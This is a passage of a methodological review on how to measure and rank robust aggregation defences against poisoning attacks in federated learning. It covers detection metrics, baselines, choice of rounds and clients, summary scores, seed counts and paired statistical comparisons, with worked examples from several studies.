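The accuracy of 94% is only four percentage points higher than a server would reach by flagging nobody. Parsa and colleagues don't report specificity, but the counts imply that it is about 97%, which gives a G-mean of 0.82. They consider precision less critical when most clients are honest, which seems reasonable if honest clients hold similar data. With non-IID data, however, the six honest clients that FedLAW excluded might be the only ones with examples of some class.

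FedLAW also had an advantage in determining how many clients to flag, because in these experiments it could give weight to at most the true number of honest clients. This probably explains why its precision and recall are almost equal, since a detector that flags exactly as many clients as there are attackers makes one false alarm for every attacker it misses.

Better detection did not always produce a better model. In the experiment above, FedLAW's model reached a test accuracy of 92.57%, compared with 92.29% for the plain mean, which doesn't flag any clients. With 20% of clients malicious, FedLAW found 80% of them and reached 92.39%, while the geometric median, which also flags none, reached 94.29%. Detection mattered far more when 40% of clients reversed their gradients and the data were split very unevenly. In that case FedLAW found 90% of the attackers and reached 87.41%, while the plain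 mean reached 10%, no better than guessing.

Removing exactly the malicious clients doesn't always produce the best model. In the melanoma experiment with one malicious client, removing only that client left 21.72% of melanomas classified as moles. The version of FedGT that estimates how many clients to remove lowered this to 16.97%. Xhemrishi and colleagues explain that some honest clients had data so unusual that it biased the model, and that FedGT sometimes removed them too. Those removals are false alarms by the usual definition, but they reduced the error that mattered most. Removing too many honest clients is harmful, though, and Xhemrishi and colleagues give this as the reason for the low balanced accuracy of FedGT's other version.

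Detection rates from different papers may also have different denominators. Xhemrishi and colleagues divide both missed attackers and false alarms by the total number of clients. Suppose five of 15 clients are malicious, and a defence misses two of them and flags one honest client. Their misdetection rate is 2/15, or 13%, but the defence has missed 40% of the attackers, so its sensitivity is 60%. Their false-alarm rate is 1/15, or 7%, while specificity is 90%. Subtracting their misdetection rate from one would give a sensitivity of 87%, and the same calculation would give 67% for a defence that flagged nobody.

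## From individual scores to a ranking of aggregators

After choosing a metric, researchers have a separate score for every combination of aggregator, attack, poisoning fraction, random seed, client and training round. To rank the aggregators, they have to reduce each one's scores to a single number, and how they do this can change which aggregator ranks first.

### Three reference points

Suppose an attack lowers aggregator A's accuracy from 70% to 68% and aggregator B's from 90% to 80%. A's accuracy drops less, but B's model is still 12 points better. A small drop may only mean that the model learned little even without the attack. Since the operator has to use whatever model training produces, accuracy under attack should decide the ranking, and the drop can help explain it.

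Three other runs help readers interpret that score. A run with the same aggregator and no attack shows how much the defence itself reduces performance. The plain mean under the same attack shows whether the defence helped. The plain mean trained without the malicious clients shows roughly what a server could achieve if it could identify them.

Malkani did all three kinds of run for standard aggregators in small medical federations. The table gives balanced accuracy (%) for the skin-image federation in which centre 0 holds 53.4% of the training data. The last two columns are calculated from the clean scores and average losses that Malkani reports.

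| Aggregator | Clean run | Centre 0 left out | Centre 0 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 49.6 | 39.0 | 30.5 |
| Centered clipping | 49.4 | 39.0 | 36.1 |
| Multi-Krum | 48.0 | 34.5 | 36.5 |
| Median | 44.3 | 36.8 | 33.0 |
| Median, weighted by data | 48.9 | 37.5 | 12.4 |
| Krum | 23.2 | 16.0 | 21.7 |

Krum loses only 1.5 points when centre 0 attacks, far less than any other rule, but its model is worse than the undefended mean's. Multi-Krum loses 11.5 points but has the best model. The weighted median scores well in the clean run but falls to the level of random guessing among eight classes under attack.

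The plain mean scores 30.5% with the attacker present and 39.0% without it, so a defence that neutralised the attack should gain about 8.5 points. Centered clipping gains 5.6 of them, or 66%, and the median gains 2.5, or 29%. This percentage is easier to interpret than a raw loss, but it is meaningless under a weak attack, when there is almost nothing to gain.

The defence has to stay on in the clean run. Malkani's server still assumed one attacker in clean runs, and as a result Krum scored 13 points below the plain mean on a breast-cancer dataset.

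Comparing an aggregator only with other robust rules, and not with the plain mean, can also mislead. *Cross-Attack Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) introduces FedTether and tests it on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, with 30% of clients running the A Little Is Enough attack. FedTether scored 35.3%, well above the median at 23.4% and Multi-Krum at 20.2%, but the plain mean scored 35.5%. The result is good evidence that FedTether does little harm under this attack, but not that it improves on the mean.

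A low attack success rate for a backdoor can mean that the model is bad. *When Does Trust Help?* (2026), a study of federated intrusion detection, found a low rate under the plain mean on one network-traffic dataset and attributed it to a weak classifier rather than to robustness.

### Losing a client's data, or suffering its attack

Malkani runs each aggregator again without the attacking client to separate the harm done by malicious updates from the loss of that client's honest data. The change from the clean run to this leave-out run measures the effect of losing the data, and the further change when the client attacks measures the damage from the attack.

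In a federation of four hospitals that predicts heart disease, Cleveland holds 41% of the training data. When Cleveland attacked, the results in percentage points were:

| Aggregator | Data loss | Attack damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −8.2 | −7.2 | −15.4 |
| Median | −19.1 | +0.3 | −18.8 |

Malkani attributes the apparent failure of rules like the median mostly to the loss of honest data, but this seems to understate the aggregator's own weakness. With the same data missing, the plain mean lost only 8.2 points. The median lost 11 points more, and that difference must come from how it combines the three remaining hospitals. Comparisons therefore need a leave-out run with the plain mean as well as one with the aggregator under test.

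The split also fails for some attacks. Malkani's version of A Little Is Enough builds the malicious update from all the honest updates, including the one the attacker would have sent. An attack run therefore puts back some of the information removed in the leave-out run, which distorted the measured damage by up to 24.9 points. Malkani left this attack out of the split.

### Which rounds to score

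Accuracy under attack often rises and falls from round to round, so a score from the last round depends partly on when training stopped. In their evaluation software, TFLlib, Chen and colleagues average over the last 10% of rounds. For an untargeted attack, they subtract the poisoned model's accuracy from the clean model's in each of these rounds and report the mean and spread of the differences. They call the spread a variance, but it is a standard deviation because the formula takes a square root.

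Suppose two aggregators both reach 85% in a clean run. Over the last ten rounds under attack, A stays at 70%, while B alternates between 50% and 80% and ends at 80%.

| Score | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in the final round | 15 | 5 |
| Mean loss over ten rounds | 15 | 20 |
| Spread over ten rounds | 0 | 15 |
| Accuracy in the best round | 70% | 80% |

B ranks above A on both the final round and the best round. But a server using B that stopped one round earlier would have ended up with a model at 50%, so A is the safer choice.

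Chen and colleagues reject final-round figures mainly because of this kind of fluctuation. A backdoor often conflicts with the model's ordinary task, so both its success rate and the accuracy on normal inputs can swing widely. A single figure doesn't show whether damage is lasting or brief, and it lets authors pick a favourable moment. The argument is convincing for untargeted attacks too, but their published results cover only backdoors.

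The formula Chen and colleagues print for the backdoor version of the score adds up 11 rounds in a 100-round run but divides by 10, so a constant success rate of 80% would come out as 88%. This is probably a slip, but anyone who copies the formula should correct it. The mean loss also measures only the drop in accuracy, so on its own it would rank the 70% model that fell to 68% ahead of the 90% model that fell to 80%.

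González and colleagues instead score each attack by the best round, which favors unstable aggregators even when they don't collapse. Suppose two aggregators both average 70% accuracy over 40 evaluations, and their accuracy varies independently around that level, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points for one and 2 points for the other. The best of the 40 will be about 71.1% for the first and 74.3% for the second, so the second scores more than three points higher only because its accuracy varies more.

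Picking the best round also requires clean test data, which a server usually lacks. If the server does have clean data, using some of it to choose a round is fair as long as the researchers compute the final score on different examples and choose the round the same way for every aggregator.

Training also has to be long enough for a fair comparison of aggregators. FLamby, the collection of medical datasets that Malkani used, sets 15 rounds for the heart-disease task. The plain mean was still improving at that point, so comparing aggregators then would have confused fast learning with robustness. Malkani used held-out training data to find when the average score stopped changing much, which was after round 106, and scored each run by the mean of its last three evaluations.

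### Which clients to score

In the FEMNIST test by Khan and colleagues, each writer's accuracy was close to the global accuracy of 82% when there was no attack. Under attack, global accuracy was 66%, and most writers fell below it. An average can be higher than most of the individual values if a minority of clients score much higher than the rest, or if the clients with the most test examples do best.

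Repairing the model with FedRecover raised global accuracy from 66% to 74%, but it did not help all writers equally, and most again scored below the average. When the server missed half of the attackers and wrongly removed half of the honest clients, every writer's accuracy ended below 66%, the average before the repair.

In Malkani's heart-disease federation, the choice between the average and the worst hospital reverses the ranking even without an attack. These are accuracies in per cent:

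| Aggregator | Average over patients | Worst hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 70.9 | 66.6 |
| Mean, weighted | 74.3 | 63.0 |
| Median | 72.8 | 69.8 |
| Median, weighted | 73.8 | 58.8 |
| Centered clipping | 73.4 | 70.7 |
| Centered clipping, weighted | 74.7 | 61.6 |

Weighted centered clipping has the best average, and the unweighted version has the best result for the worst-served hospital. Weighting raises the average by 1.3 points but lowers that hospital's result by 9.1 points. The average is taken over patients rather than hospitals, so it favours rules that give large hospitals more weight. Unless the operator cares very little about how the benefit is shared, the unweighted version seems the better choice.

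The skin-image federation is a more extreme case. Centre 0 holds more than half of the data, so the weighted median returns its update, and the other five centres have almost no influence. In a clean run, switching from the weighted mean to the weighted median lowered accuracy at centre 1 from 74.3% to 43.1%, while the overall score fell only from 54.8% to 48.9%. Malkani also trained models without each of the five smaller centres and found that taking part had raised a centre's score on its own patients by at most 0.7 points.

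An average can also hide the damage an attack does. One of Malkani's attacks on the heart-disease federation placed the malicious update one standard deviation from the mean of the honest updates. It was the mildest of the attacks on average, but the worst honest hospital lost 9.5 points under the median, compared with 0.3 under the plain mean.

A worst-client score is partly bad luck, because it is the lowest of many noisy numbers. The Swiss hospital in the heart-disease data has 16 test patients, so each one accounts for 6.25 points of its score. Running more seeds doesn't solve this, because the same 16 patients appear in every run. Malkani sets minimum amounts of test data to deal with this. In the breast-cancer federation, a region counts towards the worst-region score only if at least three of its test patients died, since the metric depends on deaths. With hundreds of clients, the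 lowest score is of little use to an operator. *FUSE* (2026), which proposes an aggregator meant to be fair to clients, instead reports accuracy for the worst 10% of clients, which is much less sensitive to a single unlucky client.

### Cells that don't belong in the average

A results grid has one cell for each combination of aggregator, attack and fraction, but some cells don't test what they appear to. Malkani finds them with two checks. The first is on the number of clients, and it marks Krum as invalid with four hospitals and one attacker. The second is on data weight, and it flags a weighted aggregator if the clients assumed to be malicious could control its output. Of 84,344 combinations, 30,130 failed the client count check, and Malkani recorded them as invalid without training a model.

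*Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) ran Krum with four clients and an assumed attacker count of one, a setting it treated as permissible but for which Malkani would have left the cells empty. Two of the paper's five attacks used a factor of −10, and under both of them every aggregator except Krum collapsed. These are Krum's most impressive results, and they are real and worth reporting, but Krum's guarantee doesn't apply to them, and an attack designed for Krum could produce very different results.

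Leaving invalid cells out of an average can favor rules that tolerate fewer attackers. In a federation of six hospitals, Krum is valid with one attacker but not two, while the median is valid in both cases. If each rule's average covers only its own valid cells, Krum's average omits the harder cells with two attackers. It is fairer to compare two rules on the cells where both are valid and to list the remaining cells separately.

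With one attacker in federations this small, the standard formula for A Little Is Enough gives a shift of zero, so there is effectively no attack. Malkani excludes these runs from the average over attacks. Including them would have made every aggregator look more robust.

Collapsed runs need a label too, especially when the metric has no upper limit. The aircraft-engine study measures prediction error and marks a cell as collapsed if its error is more than three times that of the clean run. The collapsed cells have an error of about 84, while the others range from about 17 to 26. If an aggregator scored 20 under three attacks and 84 under two, its average would be 45.6, which isn't close to any of the five results. It is more useful to report that the aggregator collapsed under two of the five attacks and scored 20 under the others.

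### Four summaries, four winners

The following invented grid gives the accuracy of four aggregators under two attacks, P and Q, at three poisoning fractions:

| Aggregator | P, 5% | P, 10% | P, 40% | Q, 5% | Q, 10% | Q, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 90 | 80 | 45 | 88 | 78 | 49 |
| X | 64 | 64 | 63 | 64 | 63 | 62 |
| Y | 91 | 82 | 68 | 91 | 40 | 10 |
| Z | 76 | 74 | 66 | 76 | 74 | 58 |

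Researchers commonly reduce each row to one number in one of four ways. The average is the mean of the six scores, and the worst-case score is the lowest of them. For the average rank, researchers rank the aggregators within each column, with 1 as the best, and average each aggregator's ranks. For the area under the fraction curve, they plot accuracy against the poisoning fraction for each attack, join the points with straight lines, and divide the area underneath by the width of the range of fractions.

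| Aggregator | Average | Worst case | Average rank | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | **71.7** | 45 | 2.33 | 66.0 |
| X | 63.3 | **62** | 3.17 | 63.1 |
| Y | 63.7 | 10 | **2.00** | 53.7 |
| Z | 70.7 | 58 | 2.50 | **69.0** |

Every aggregator wins once.

The average suits an operator who expects something like the grid's mix of conditions, as when faults are accidental and their frequency is roughly known. The average also depends heavily on which conditions the researchers chose to include. If they added two near-copies of attack P that gave the same scores as P, Y's average would rise to 72.0 and overtake W's.

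The worst-case score suits an operator who faces a deliberate attacker, because the attacker can choose the attack after the operator has chosen the aggregator. Including near-copies of an attack doesn't affect the score. However, the poisoning fractions have to be credible. If an operator can rule out more than 10% malicious clients, W has the best worst case, at 78, and choosing X would give up about 15 points to protect against larger fractions that won't occur. González and colleagues avoid mixing fractions by computing a separate worst case for each number of attackers and each level of data heterogeneity.

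Average rank is useful for combining datasets scored on different scales, such as accuracy on one and prediction error on another. It ignores the size of the differences, so Y wins by being one to three points ahead in four columns, despite falling to 10% in the last. Average rank is therefore a poor basis for choosing what to deploy. A good rank may also reflect a tiny lead. *Protocol Choices Matter More Than the Aggregation Algorithm* (2026) compared training methods for predicting deaths in hospital, without any attacks. In one test, SCAFFOLD ranked first in all five seeds, but its AUC lead was only 0.007 to 0.011.

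The area suits an operator who can't say what the poisoning fraction will be and considers every value in a range about equally likely. Unlike the average, it doesn't give low fractions extra weight just because the researchers tested more of them. The distance from 10% to 40% makes up six sevenths of the range here, so Z benefits from still performing well at 40%. The result depends on where the range ends, and W would win if the study stopped at 10%.

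### A published table

The same conflict occurs in real results. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) proposes a new aggregator and compares it with older ones under six attacks. These are the mean accuracies of four older rules at one level of data heterogeneity, with each rule's average and its average rank among the four added. GA and BF presumably stand for Gaussian noise and bit-flipping. In a mimic attack, the malicious clients copy an honest one.

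| Attack | Geometric median | Trimmed mean | Median | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 96.25 | 93.93 | 94.03 | 95.72 |
| A Little Is Enough | 90.67 | 91.57 | 90.92 | 90.30 |
| BF | 9.15 | 33.62 | 75.67 | 10.44 |
| Inner-product manipulation | 90.91 | 74.99 | 52.77 | 93.61 |
| Label-flip | 96.70 | 91.78 | 92.87 | 94.85 |
| Mimic | 93.03 | 93.20 | 90.56 | 71.34 |
| Average | 79.5 | 79.8 | 82.8 | 76.0 |
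| Worst case | 9.15 | 33.62 | 52.77 | 10.44 |
| Average rank | 2.17 | 2.50 | 2.67 | 2.67 |

The geometric median has the best average rank but the lowest worst-case score. It does well under five attacks but fails completely under the sixth, which an attacker would soon discover. The median ties for last on average rank but comes first on both of the other measures.

The ranks also depend on which rules are in the table. The trimmed mean is ahead of the median and Krum, but all three would tie at 2.00 if the geometric median were removed. A paper could therefore change the order of two old aggregators by adding another, without any new information about either.

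The median's worst-case score of 52.77 has a standard deviation of 33.67 across runs, so it averages over very different outcomes. When scores vary this much, averaging over seeds before or after taking the minimum can change the worst-case score. Suppose three runs under inner-product manipulation scored 90, 60 and 8, and all three runs under BF scored 76. Averaging first gives 52.7 for inner-product manipulation and 76 for BF, so the worst case is 52.7. Taking the lower score for each seed first gives 76, 60 and 8, which average 48.

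*Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* averages scores before taking the minimum, while *FUSE* takes the minimum over seven attacks before averaging. Averaging first assumes an attacker who picks the attack that works best in general. Taking the minimum first makes the stronger assumption that the attacker knows which attack will work best in each run.

The worst-case score is also more sensitive to chance. If seven attacks were equally harmful and their scores varied independently with a standard deviation of 3 points, the lowest score would average about 4 points below the true level, and adding more attacks would lower it further. Worst-case scores from papers with different numbers of attacks or different amounts of noise are therefore not directly comparable, even if the aggregator and dataset are the same.

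### How many seeds

A random seed fixes the chance elements of a run, such as the initial model and the order of the examples. If the scores from n seeds have a standard deviation of s, the 95% confidence interval for their mean extends t·s/√n on each side, where t depends on n and is 2.78 for five seeds. With a standard deviation of 3 points, this gives:

| Seeds | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 3 | ±7.5 |
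| 5 | ±3.7 |
| 10 | ±2.1 |
| 20 | ±1.4 |

A single seed gives no interval. Papers also use the ± sign for different things. FUSE's tables give the standard deviation across seeds, while Malkani's give the 95% interval. With 20 seeds, the ± value for a 95% interval is less than half the standard deviation, so a reader who missed the difference would think that Malkani's runs varied less than they did. TFLlib's spread over late rounds measures fluctuation within one run, so it can't replace repeated runs.

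Small samples can produce false results. *When Does Trust Help?* began with three seeds, which suggested a large and significant difference between two defences on one dataset. With six seeds, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.20). In another setting, a backdoor's success rate against one defence rose from 36% to 48% when the number of seeds doubled.

A large grid doesn't make up for running each cell only once. If 25 cells each have a true score of 70 and their measured scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 3 points, the average will be accurate to within about a point, but the lowest score will be around 64. The average may also be less accurate than this, because cells that share a seed often err in the same direction.

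Noise can also make equally good aggregators appear to differ. If a study ran ten equally good aggregators on five separate seeds each, with a standard deviation of 3 points across seeds, the top and bottom of the table would typically be about four points apart. One way to check a ranking is to resample the seeds with replacement many times and recompute the ranking each time. If the original winner comes first in only 40% of the resamples, the paper should report a tie.

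### Pairing the runs

Researchers can get much more out of the same number of runs by giving every aggregator the same seeds, data splits and malicious clients. Some seeds are harder than others, and pairing removes this difference from the comparison. In this example, A beats B on all five seeds:

| Seed | A | B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 68 | 2 |
| 2 | 74 | 72 | 2 |
| 3 | 67 | 66 | 1 |
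| 4 | 72 | 70 | 2 |
| 5 | 77 | 74 | 3 |

A researcher who treated these as ten unrelated runs would estimate A's lead as 2 ± 5.1 points, which is no evidence of a lead. The interval for the paired differences is 2 ± 0.9.

Runs with the same seed can still train on different batches, because leaving out one client can change the random numbers the remaining clients receive. In Malkani's runs, excluded hospitals don't train but still draw their random numbers every round, so the other hospitals see the same batches in the clean, leave-out and attack runs. The exception is the attack that sends random noise, because generating the noise also uses up random numbers.

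Pairing can't remove the limits of a very small sample. A sign-flip test calculates how often a difference this large would occur if each pair's winner were a matter of chance. Five pairs have 2⁵ = 32 possible patterns of winners, and the same aggregator wins every pair in two of them. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 2/32 = 0.0625, so five seeds can't reach the usual threshold of 0.05, however large the difference. Six seeds can reach it, because the smallest possible p-value falls to 2/64 = 0.031.

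FUSE's worst-case score on CIFAR-10 was 30 points higher than that of FLTrust, the defence that uses clean server data, and FUSE won on all five seeds. The FUSE paper acknowledges the lower limit of 0.0625 on the p-value and also reports 95% intervals from bootstrapping, which means resampling the five differences many times. These intervals exclude zero, but that adds little, because all five differences are positive and so every resampled average must be too. The size of the lead is more convincing than either calculation.

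The seeds should also differ from those used for tuning. The researchers in the hospital-mortality study had tuned their settings on one of the seeds, so they repeated the analysis without it. SCAFFOLD still came first on all nine remaining seeds in both databases.

### Runs that fail

Some runs crash or produce no usable model, and leaving them out can hide the weakness that a test should find. If an aggregator scores 69, 70, 71 and 72 on four seeds and collapses to 10 on the fifth, its average is 58.4 with the failed run and 70.5 without it. If a run failed because the disk was full, the researchers should rerun the same seed. If the attack made the model's numbers grow until the program stopped, the run should count as a collapse and get a score fixed in advance, such as that of random guessing.

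On AGNews, a set of news articles, FUSE's comparison uses only the four seeds that completed all seven attacks, and it pairs results by seed. The lead over Krum is 15.4 points, with an interval from 4.6 to 26.2, but one more bad seed could change it considerably. Four pairs also can't give a p-value below 0.125.

Malkani met the same problem in clean runs. At FLamby's learning rate for the breast-cancer data, the plain mean collapsed in 10 of 20 seeds, judged on held-out training data. Before starting the main experiments, Malkani lowered the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.003 for every aggregator. Dropping the ten collapsed seeds instead would have produced a respectable baseline that half of real attempts would fail to reach.
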